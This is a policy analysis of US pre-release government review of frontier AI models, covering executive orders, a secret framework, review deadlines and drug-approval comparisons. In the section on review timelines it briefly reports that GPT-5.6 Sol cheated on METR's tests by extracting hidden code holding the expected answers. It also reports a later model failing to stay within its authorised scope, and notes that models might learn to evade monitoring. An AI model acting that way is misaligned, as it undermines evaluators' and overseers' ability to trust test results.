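OpenAI began discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before Anthropic's models went offline. Over about a month it showed them its release plans and what the models could do, and Altman met White House officials in early June. On 24 June he spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked the company to start the release with a small group of partners. Axios' source said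 they asked because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI released the three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) on 26 June to about 20 companies. The government had approved each company, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI had known that it might have to stagger the release but, even after a month of meetings, had not expected the government to approve customers one by one.

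OpenAI's published safety policy didn't help either. It sets a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and OpenAI judged that Sol fell short of it. In tests on the code of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some parts of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. The government evidently used a lower or different threshold.

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced a public release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

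Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a source said the government had given permission for the GPT-5.6 release, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official was correct about the law, since the June order rules out compulsory clearance. But Lutnick had reportedly wanted the government's approval, and OpenAI held the public release until officials had finished testing, so a developer planning its next launch would be unwise to rely on the official's statement.

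### What customers lost, and what the companies asked for

When Fable 5 became unavailable, developers found that automated work had stopped mid-task. Companies hurried to replace it with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, Axios reported. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models. But some businesses had built Fable 5 into their own software, sometimes through settings that automatically adopt the newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that use by a foreign employee might count as an export, so these businesses had to find every tool that called the model.

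The ban made no exception for allies, although UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5 in the weeks before. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers had been studying the model and hospitals had been piloting it. Brian Hengesbaugh, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, advised companies to plan for AI models becoming unavailable, as they do for other business interruptions. That advice is sensible, but keeping a second model ready costs money, which will make customers less willing to buy from developers whose models might be withdrawn.

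OpenAI's restrictions did much less damage, because most customers only had to wait two weeks for something they didn't already have. OpenAI still objected that the arrangement kept good tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems against attack.

Both companies asked for a defined process for government involvement. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had argued for this power in an essay published days before the letter arrived. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers. In its 26 June announcement, OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process" under the executive order and said that government control over access should not become the "long-term default".

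Anthropic also proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could get it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. A government could not simply adopt a scale written by the companies it would be judging. Still, the two sides had no shared definition of "serious" when they argued on 12 June about whether a weakness was serious.

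### The five questions, asked of both cases

This is how far each company could have answered the five questions about predictability before its launch.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the regime cover my model? | No answer. Commerce named the two models three days after their release | Partly. Officials were clearly interested, but "Mythos-like" had no public definition |
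| How long will the review take? | No answer. The letter had no end date | No answer. Altman hoped for a couple of weeks |
| What will evaluators test against? | No answer. Governments tested the safeguards, but nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak had to be | No answer. OpenAI's own threshold did not settle the matter |
| What can follow from the result? | Partly. Officials had threatened export controls over Mythos Preview, but not over a jailbreak of Fable 5 | Partly. OpenAI expected a staggered release, but not approval of each customer |
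| Can the government reopen the decision? | No answer. Testing before launch gave no protection afterwards | No answer. Anthropic's case had shown that it could, but not on what grounds |

OpenAI could answer a little more than Anthropic, mainly because Anthropic's models had gone offline two weeks earlier. After the June letter, an administration official had told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration. This was a kind of rule, but it came from an unnamed official in a news story, after Anthropic had already done what it prohibited.

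The government's later treatment of GPT-5.6 weakens the suspicion that it acted against Anthropic purely because of the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. OpenAI had no such quarrel, yet the government also restricted its model, which had similar abilities. Those restrictions were much milder, perhaps because OpenAI had better relations with the government or because nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6.

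### Could the government have waited for a procedure?

Officials can reply, as the export lawyer Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, that a new danger may require action before anyone has written rules for it. If officials believed that a jailbreak would give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. A mistaken suspension costs a lot of money and badly damages trust, but the developer can restore access, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid. The commentator thezvi came close to this view in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, writing that there was no real jailbreak but that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down anyway.

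This is a good argument for acting quickly on 12 June, if officials believed what Amazon and the NSA had told them, but a weaker defence of acting without any procedure, because the danger had been foreseen. Anthropic had said publicly that jailbreaks were likely. The government had helped to test the safeguards, and the NSA already wanted emergency controls. Officials could have told Anthropic before 9 June what kind of finding would lead them to demand a withdrawal.

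Urgency doesn't explain the letter's lack of detail either. The letter did not specify the government's security concern, so Anthropic had to infer what to fix from a report it believed was the basis of the order. A government that wants a dangerous flaw fixed quickly has good reason to describe it to the people who can fix it. Some of the evidence may have been secret, but officials could have briefed Anthropic's staff in person, as they were doing within three days.

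The case for skipping procedure also weakens as time passes. Officials cannot hold a hearing in 90 minutes, but in 18 days they can give written reasons, set an expiry date and let someone outside the dispute review the evidence. The "is informed" letter had none of these safeguards. An emergency power could include them all, and Congress has proposals for emergency powers before it.

There was no emergency with GPT-5.6. The model was not yet on sale, and officials had been seeing previews of it for about a month. They could have agreed with OpenAI on the number of partners, the tests and an end date well before 26 June. OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step while the administration worked out the process promised in the executive order.

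## What did the executive order of June 2026 settle, and what did it leave open?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3, which covers frontier models, is less than two pages long and leaves most of the detail to the voluntary framework. The White House has not published that framework, so the order's text is still the best public evidence of how the process works.

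The order deals mainly with cybersecurity, and section 3 covers only a model's cyber capabilities. A model that was dangerously good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside section 3, although CAISI could still test that model under its agreements. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider move in federal policy from AI safety towards AI security.

### From a developer's first inquiry to the partner release

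The process starts when a developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. Asking is voluntary, but the benchmark is classified, so a developer whose model has strong cyber skills can't work out the answer alone and should expect to talk to officials, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out.

The government then uses that benchmark to assess the model's cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, are jointly responsible for developing the benchmark. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of CISA. The text published in the Federal Register is a little unclear about whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold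 for all models or finding that one model has crossed it. The more natural reading is that the director does both. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model is covered without learning why.

Once a model is covered, the government may have its 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner and gets access first. Some press accounts omit this detail. For example, JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) placed the 30 days before public release, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* shortened the phrase to "before release".

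The order puts no limit on how long the partner stage can last, so a developer planning a launch needs the exact wording. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 with partners for 13 days. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then did the same, the public would get the model 43 days after government access began. The partner stage can be much longer. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners in April and was still holding back a general release in June. The text does not cover a developer that skips the partner stage, as one that publishes its model's weights might well do.

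The order also sets no time limit for deciding whether a model is covered. The 30 days apply only to models that are already covered, so a slow decision could delay a launch without the government exceeding its 30 days.

Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days for its review. The legal analysis on Mondaq calls the cut to 30 days the most important change in the final version and a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. Trump had already called off one signing because he didn't want the government to slow down innovation. The shorter period makes a developer's timetable much easier to plan, but it gives evaluators less time, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks.

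The order also requires "appropriate" protection for whatever a developer hands over, including rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders. This goes further than NIST's public announcements of its testing agreements, but the terms are presumably in the framework. They matter because a government that collects details of several companies' unreleased models becomes an attractive target for spies, a risk the Congressional Research Service also raises.

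### Who chooses the trusted partners?

Developers and the government are to "collaborate" in selecting the trusted partners that get early access. The stated aims are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. The drafters may have had rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities in mind, since Section 2 directs agencies to help them get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But the order doesn't define a trusted partner, set criteria for choosing one or specify who prevails if the developer and the government disagree.

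Such disagreements are likely. Anthropic and the administration had already fallen out over which organisations could use Mythos Preview. Partner status is also worth money, because a bank or software company with early access can repair its systems before its competitors can. Without criteria, an applicant can't know why officials turned it down, and a developer can't tell customers whether they are likely to qualify.

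### What the clause on licensing rules out

The disclaimer of licensing power in section 3(c) applies only to section 3 itself, so it doesn't protect developers from a government veto of their models. Officials can't cite section 3 as authority for a licensing scheme, but section 5(a) preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict two of Anthropic's models ten days after the order without contradicting it.

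The clause doesn't prevent informal pressure either. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned in June that the review period, the partner stage and the clearinghouse for software flaws could together "harden into de facto compliance expectations". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, went further in August, telling Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Outsiders will have trouble checking these predictions and judgments while companies can keep their participation secret.

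### The framework and its first known use

The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that the title is public only because the government had to list the document among the records it was withholding in a lawsuit.

Accounts differ on which companies saw the framework before it was final. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August, Semafor reported that those three companies and Meta had yet to see the details. It also reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. Officials briefed a handful of companies later that day. They said they would not publish the framework, but they planned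 a public event later in the month to promote it.

OpenAI put a model through the process within weeks. In early September, Altman said the company had submitted its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and called the review "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He added that working closely with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models became more capable.

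This is an improvement on June, when OpenAI had no procedure to follow and officials approved its customers one by one. Astra came out about a month after the agencies finished the framework, so the review does not seem to have caused a long delay. But in the remarks CBS News reported, Altman did not say whether the NSA designated Astra as covered, how long the government had access or whether it asked for any changes. OpenAI also has good reason to avoid criticizing the officials, since it will need them to review its next model. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place.

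### Secret tests and secret rules

The Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), two advocacy groups, wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. More than two dozen organisations joined them, from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it, but said it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that Congress needs to see the framework while it works on its own AI legislation.

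Their other main objection concerns competition. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. A large developer that attended the briefing can plan a launch around rules that its smaller rivals have never seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same complaint. The disadvantage may be small today, because few small companies build models with cyber skills near the frontier. But coverage depends on a model's capability, not its developer's size, so a small company could cross the threshold without knowing what happens next. Open-source developers have the most to lose from finding out late, because they can't withdraw a model once people have copied it.

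Secrecy could also weaken the scheme. People in the industry told Semafor they worried that companies that hadn't been briefed would stay out because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to. The scheme is voluntary, so the government would then see fewer models.

The White House has argued that aspects of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret, TechRadar reported. For the test tasks this is convincing, and not only because developers could train their models to pass. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the tasks which attacks the NSA expects and which it has overlooked. (Whether the threshold should also be secret is a harder question, which depends on what a capability benchmark can show.)

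The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the procedure. An attacker would probably gain little from knowing whom a developer should contact, when the 30 days start, which agencies will see the model or how to contest a designation. The order already discloses the maximum period of access and the official who decides. The case for withholding the names of trusted partners is stronger, because a hospital or bank with access to an unreleased hacking model is a tempting target. But publishing the criteria for choosing partners would reveal very little.

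Senators asked for roughly this division in August. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), they requested an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, setting out the "public process and standards" for deciding when a model is risky enough to restrict. They argued that clear standards would strengthen national security by preserving the incentive to build and use trusted American models.

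On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies, to ask four agencies for the framework's text, the names of participants and the legal authority for the scheme. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In its complaint, it argued that the value of the records "is measured in weeks", since new models were already going through the review. The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found, and said that it could not separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing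 Framework* also reported the refusal.

The government's legal grounds for withholding the framework are hard to reconcile with what was known in August. It relied partly on Exemption 1, which protects properly classified information, yet Constantin had reported that only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, not the framework. Officials may have included some classified details in the document, but the usual remedy is to black those out and release the rest. The government also relied on Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations and legal advice, but courts are generally reluctant to let an agency use it to hide a policy it has adopted and put into practice. The third ground, Exemption 3, may be the strongest. It applies where another statute requires or permits secrecy, and Congress has given the NSA unusually broad protection for information about its activities.

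The framework was therefore still secret in early November, three months after its completion. Officials may have revised it in that time without telling anyone outside the companies that use it.

### What the Super Intelligence Force changes

On 4 October, Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", on social media. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and it has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Its recommendations are therefore due about 1 February 2027.

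Nothing in the announcement amends the June order. None of the Force's four leaders holds an office that section 3 names, so on paper the NSA's director still decides which models are covered. But the Force could recommend replacing the arrangement, and Clayton seems open to compulsion. On 17 October he said that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat", and he is considering a duty on developers to report incidents, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) described. He would have to persuade a president who has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

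For now the Force seems more interested in the September accord than in the June framework. When its members met the accord's signatories on 3 December, they set dates for hiring auditors, convening board committees and adopting internal controls. CNA's report of the meeting does not mention access to models before release. A developer may therefore have to satisfy the NSA about a model's cyber capabilities and the Force about the developer's internal controls, without any public explanation of how the two relate.

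### How long can an order last?

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was stricter than the 2026 order in one important respect, because it used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. That requirement ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The unenforceable 2024 testing agreements outlived this binding duty, probably because they still suited both sides, while the order that imposed the duty had lost the one supporter it needed. No one can count on the 2026 order outlasting Trump's support for it, and he has already changed his mind about its contents once.

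An order also can't appropriate money or change a statute. The agencies have to carry out the June order with funds they already have, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the government says the clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, needs legal protections that were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them. Mondaq notes that the law behind such protections has lapsed repeatedly.

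### How far the order answers a developer's questions

The order's published text, on its own, partly answers four of a developer's five questions about predictability and does not answer the fifth, about reopening.

| Question | What the order settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the regime cover my model? | The NSA's director decides, based on cyber capability, and a developer can ask during development | The threshold, the time needed for an answer and any way to challenge it |
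| How long will the review take? | The government has access for up to 30 days before partners do | The length of the partner stage, and what happens if testers haven't finished |
| What will evaluators test against? | A classified cyber benchmark | The tests and the pass mark |
| What can follow from the result? | Section 3 authorises no compulsory licence | Whether officials can ask for changes or delay, and who has the last word on partners |
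| Can the government reopen the decision? | Nothing | The grounds, the notice and the decision-maker, while agencies keep their other legal powers |

The seven unpublished pages may fill some of these gaps for the companies that have read them, but everyone else has to rely on the order's text.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes that would keep the order's basic design. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outsider to catch technical mistakes. One change would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These non-profit laboratories work mainly for government sponsors and already have secure facilities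 and experience in both AI and cybersecurity. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The government already divides the work in a similar way when it approves cloud computing services for federal use.

Under the other proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions the partners perform. A water utility could then check whether it was eligible, and a developer could draw up a realistic list of partners before approaching the government.

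The research centres would be independent of the developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They would be less independent of the government, since the Defense Department sponsors several of them and the NSA is part of that department. They could probably catch a badly designed test, but they would be less able to resist a department determined to restrict a model. The Federation admits that another assessor would add time and cost, which could be a serious problem when the government has only 30 days. Publishing partner criteria would be much easier, because it would reveal no test tasks and add no step to the review of a model.

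## How long should a review take, and what should happen when the deadline passes?

The June order allows the government at most 30 calendar days of access, which is 20 to 22 weekdays. That is about the minimum that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI considers appropriate for most model evaluations, 20 business days. (Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with EU law.) In practice, evaluators have usually had much less than 20 business days.

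### How long evaluators have had

Developers and evaluators only occasionally disclose access times in the reports they publish with a new model. The blogger miclchen collected the published figures up to April 2026 in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and then spot-checking the results. The table uses the list's entries for 2025 and 2026 and adds GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June.

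| Model and launch | Evaluator | Access before launch | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | METR did most of the work in a single week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | METR tested an earlier version of the model |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | METR said it had "only three weeks" |
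| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks, with three weeks of testing | Preliminary results came six days before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days at most | Early version, at what Anthropic called "fairly short notice" |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Preliminary findings came after ten days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI and CAISI | 8 days and one week | CAISI's week included at least two or three days of trying to defeat the safeguards |
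| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI, CAISI and Apollo Research | 3 working days, one week and less than 12 days | Apollo gave no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | SecureBio tested two pre-release versions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | METR could not produce a reliable measurement |

Only GPT-5 reached the European figure. METR got access exactly 20 weekdays before the launch, although it didn't use all of them for testing. The two government bodies in the table never had more than eight days. These figures may not be typical, since many developers don't disclose how long outsiders had. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also found that outsiders rarely got access more than a few weeks before launch.

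The entry for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a short window can prevent a formal assessment. Apollo received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo decided that it would need a lot of time to develop the right experiments, so it did not provide a formal assessment.

### What takes the time

An evaluator first has to connect its test software to the developer's model and learn how the model uses tools. It then tries various prompts and tools to get the model's best performance, because a poorly designed test can make a capable model look weak. Each task has to run several times, since a model's answers vary, and staff have to read the records. Tests also break for technical reasons, and staff have to fix and rerun them.

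Evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. With 20 business days or more they can do these things, which makes them less likely to miss or exaggerate a dangerous capability. The paper assumes that the number of staff stays the same, so a longer window also means more hours of expert work. A government that wants a faster review could hire more people instead. That would probably speed up reading records a lot, but designing new tests much less.

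Some problems in a review can't be solved by allowing more time. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and the higher figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR still judged that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of existing models, partly because OpenAI had shared other test scores. A reviewer can therefore sometimes reach a useful decision without a precise measurement, if the developer shares its own data.

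That data also saves time, because evaluators don't have to repeat work they can inspect. Much of an outside evaluation can also run alongside the developer's tests. According to miclchen, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-4o about ten weeks before its launch in May 2024. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much before release that the evaluators' version is no longer a good guide to the released one. This risk matters more for safeguards, which evaluators have to test in nearly final form, than for a first look at dangerous capabilities.

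Some questions don't belong in a pre-release review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that evaluators have trouble judging a developer's internal safeguards from outside the company. METR says that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade its developer's monitoring. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March, on a schedule that didn't depend on any company's launch. Moving such work out of the launch review would leave more of the 30 days for examining the model being launched.

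### Why a slower review can bring an earlier launch

A developer planning a launch has to consider the slowest likely review as well as the average one.

Suppose Review A always takes 30 days, while Review B takes 10 days with probability 0.8 and 90 days with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 26 days. The developer announces a launch date on the day it submits the model. If the review ends before that date, the developer holds the model until then, at a cost of one unit a day. If the review ends after it, each day of delay costs nine units, because customers have made plans and the developer has booked advertising and computing power.

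Under Review A the developer announces day 30 and pays nothing for holding or lateness. Under Review B, if it announces some day D between 10 and 90, its expected cost is

0.8 × (D − 10) + 0.2 × 9 × (90 − D) = 154 − D.

| Announced date under Review B | Expected cost of holding | Expected cost of lateness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 0 | 0.2 × 80 × 9 = 144 | 144 |
| Day 30 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 0.2 × 60 × 9 = 108 | 124 |
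| Day 90 | 0.8 × 80 = 64 | 0 | 64 |

The total falls by one unit for every day that the developer pushes the date back, reaches its lowest point at day 90, and then rises because further delay only holds back a cleared model. Review B is four days faster on average than Review A, but it leads to a launch 60 days later. The conclusion doesn't change if each day of the review also adds one unit, because the total is then 30 units under Review A and at least 90 under Review B.

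The result depends on the cost of lateness. If each day of lateness costs exactly four times as much as a day of holding, every date from day 10 to day 90 has the same expected cost. If lateness costs less than that, the developer should announce day 10 and accept a one-in-five chance of missing it. The example also assumes that the developer knows the odds, that costs rise evenly with each day, that the review always ends in clearance and that nothing else delays the launch.

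The most doubtful assumption is that the developer has to announce a date so early. If it can wait until the review is over, Review B is better, since the model usually comes out after 10 days, and after 26 on average. OpenAI did roughly this in July 2026, when it announced the public release of GPT-5.6 two days ahead. But large customers will want some idea of the date well before that.

Developers' own tests also delay releases. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. A government review that always finished in 30 days would remove only one source of uncertainty about release dates. It could not have prevented that delay, and the government should not have wanted it to.

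A deadline helps mainly by shortening the slowest reviews. If the government had to finish Review B by day 30, the average would fall from 26 days to 14, and the developer could safely announce day 30 as the release date. But the evaluators would lose 60 days on the models that had been taking 90, and those might well be the most dangerous ones. Whether the deadline is a good idea depends on what happens to a model they haven't finished testing by day 30.

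### Starting, stopping and restarting the count

How long a developer waits under a 30-day deadline depends on when the 30 days begin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a ten-month target for reviewing most new drugs since 1997. Since October 2012, the ten months for a drug with a new active ingredient have begun only after a 60-day period in which the FDA checks that the application is complete, so the target date falls about twelve months after the company applies.

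The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks, starts counting the days of a review when it accepts a company's notice. Companies usually send a draft first and answer questions about it, so weeks can pass before the count begins. An AI agency that decided for itself when a submission was complete could also delay a launch. It would be fairer to publish a list of what a developer must hand over, start the count once evaluators have a working model and everything on the list, and give the agency a few days to point out anything missing.

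The count of days also has to pause when the developer holds up the review. Evaluators can't test a model if the developer's servers are down, and a developer shouldn't benefit from taking two weeks to answer a simple question. American merger law deals with this problem through the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, under which companies planning a large merger usually notify the government and wait 30 days. If officials make a "second request" for information, the wait continues until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied.

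Officials make second requests in only a few percent of reported deals, but the investigations that follow often last most of a year. Merger review is thus a real version of Review B, quick for nearly everyone and very slow for a few. Merging companies handle the uncertainty by agreeing in their contract on an "outside date" after which either can cancel the deal. An AI developer could write something similar into its contracts with large customers, but it can't do so with millions of ordinary users.

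A changed model is harder to handle than a late document. Developers keep improving a model during testing, and the purpose of testing is to fix what the evaluators find. Restarting the review after every change would make developers reluctant to fix anything in the last week, but never restarting it would let them submit a weak version and release a stronger one. Drug law again offers a compromise, since a major amendment to an application can add three months to the FDA's target without restarting the review. For an AI model, repairing a safeguard might add a few days for retesting that safeguard, while further training that made the model more capable would start a new review.

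Small updates to a model already on the market could have a shorter track. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access is enough for a minor update and that evaluators need much deeper access when capabilities increase sharply. A legislature should expect many companies to seek the faster track. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that more than half of the products had used a special designation or an expedited pathway, though many may have deserved it. An AI developer would have a strong incentive to describe a large change as a small one, so evaluators would need to run at least a quick capability test before accepting that description.

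Extensions can undermine a deadline even if the law limits them. The foreign investment committee has 45 days for a review, another 45 for an investigation and 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide, for a maximum of 120 days. But the committee can let companies withdraw and refile their notice, which restarts the count. Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel did this in September 2024, and the decision moved past that year's presidential election.

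Companies agree to refile because the likely alternative is a refusal. An AI developer would be in the same position if officials told it on day 29 that they could either recommend against release or have another month. To fix the maximum, a law would have to count the days across every submission of the same model and require written reasons for any extension. The reasons would also help the developer estimate whether to expect one extra week or four.

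### Release or wait?

If the government misses its deadline, the rules can either let the developer release the model or make it keep waiting. The first approach, deemed clearance, is familiar from merger law, where companies may merge once the waiting period ends unless the government gets a court to stop them. Gottheimer's bill, the American AI Security Act, would also let a developer deploy after a missed deadline.

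Deemed clearance lets a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline, so officials have a strong reason to finish on time. It works badly if the agency has too few staff. Three launches in one month could overwhelm CAISI, and the third model might reach the public almost untested. If the days keep counting while the agency waits for answers, the developer also has a reason to be slow and vague. Pausing the count removes that incentive, but the agency may then ask for information it doesn't need just to gain time. Merging companies sometimes withdraw and refile voluntarily to give officials another 30 days, because they fear that officials who run out of time will make a second request for information.

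When a drug review misses its deadline, the drug stays off the market. This protects the public better than allowing release by default while a review is unfinished, and it gives the company a reason to submit everything at once and answer questions quickly. But it gives the agency little reason to hurry, because officials will be blamed if they clear a dangerous model, while hardly anyone will notice if they hold up a harmless one for two months. A deadline of this kind has little force unless missing it has consequences for the agency, such as losing money or having to explain the delay to the legislature.

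The better default depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 within hours in June 2026 because the model ran on computers it controlled or could cut off. If a government wrongly allows the release of such a model, it can still act later. Nobody can recall published weights, so the case for waiting is much stronger for models released that way. If a review is unfinished at the deadline, a law could take a middle course and let the developer release the model to trusted partners immediately and to everyone else after one extension. The developer would have two dates to plan around, and the evaluators would get more time without delaying the partners' access.

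### What deadlines did to drug reviews

Drug approval offers the best evidence on how an agency behaves under a deadline. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the FDA accepted time limits for its reviews. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that, as of 2008, the FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for "priority" drugs, although no law required it to meet these targets. Average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

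The deadlines were not the only cause of this, because the fees also paid for more reviewers. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. CAISI would probably need both deadlines and more staff, since a tighter deadline alone would mostly make reviews less thorough.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the timing of 1,034 new drug approvals by the FDA between 1950 and 2008 in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of review, given that it hadn't yet done so. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, this rate was about eight times as high in month six as in month four. By month eight it had fallen nearly twelvefold. Approvals had not bunched like this before the deadlines existed. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the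 bunching moved too, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused it.

The study then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs from the years after 1992. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind of label warning, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal figure is very imprecise, and the study's standard error is compatible with a range of about 1.5 to 32 times.

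The likely explanation is that reviewers rushed as the deadline approached. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to consult outside advisers and to finish the labels, which tell doctors about a drug's risks. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee.

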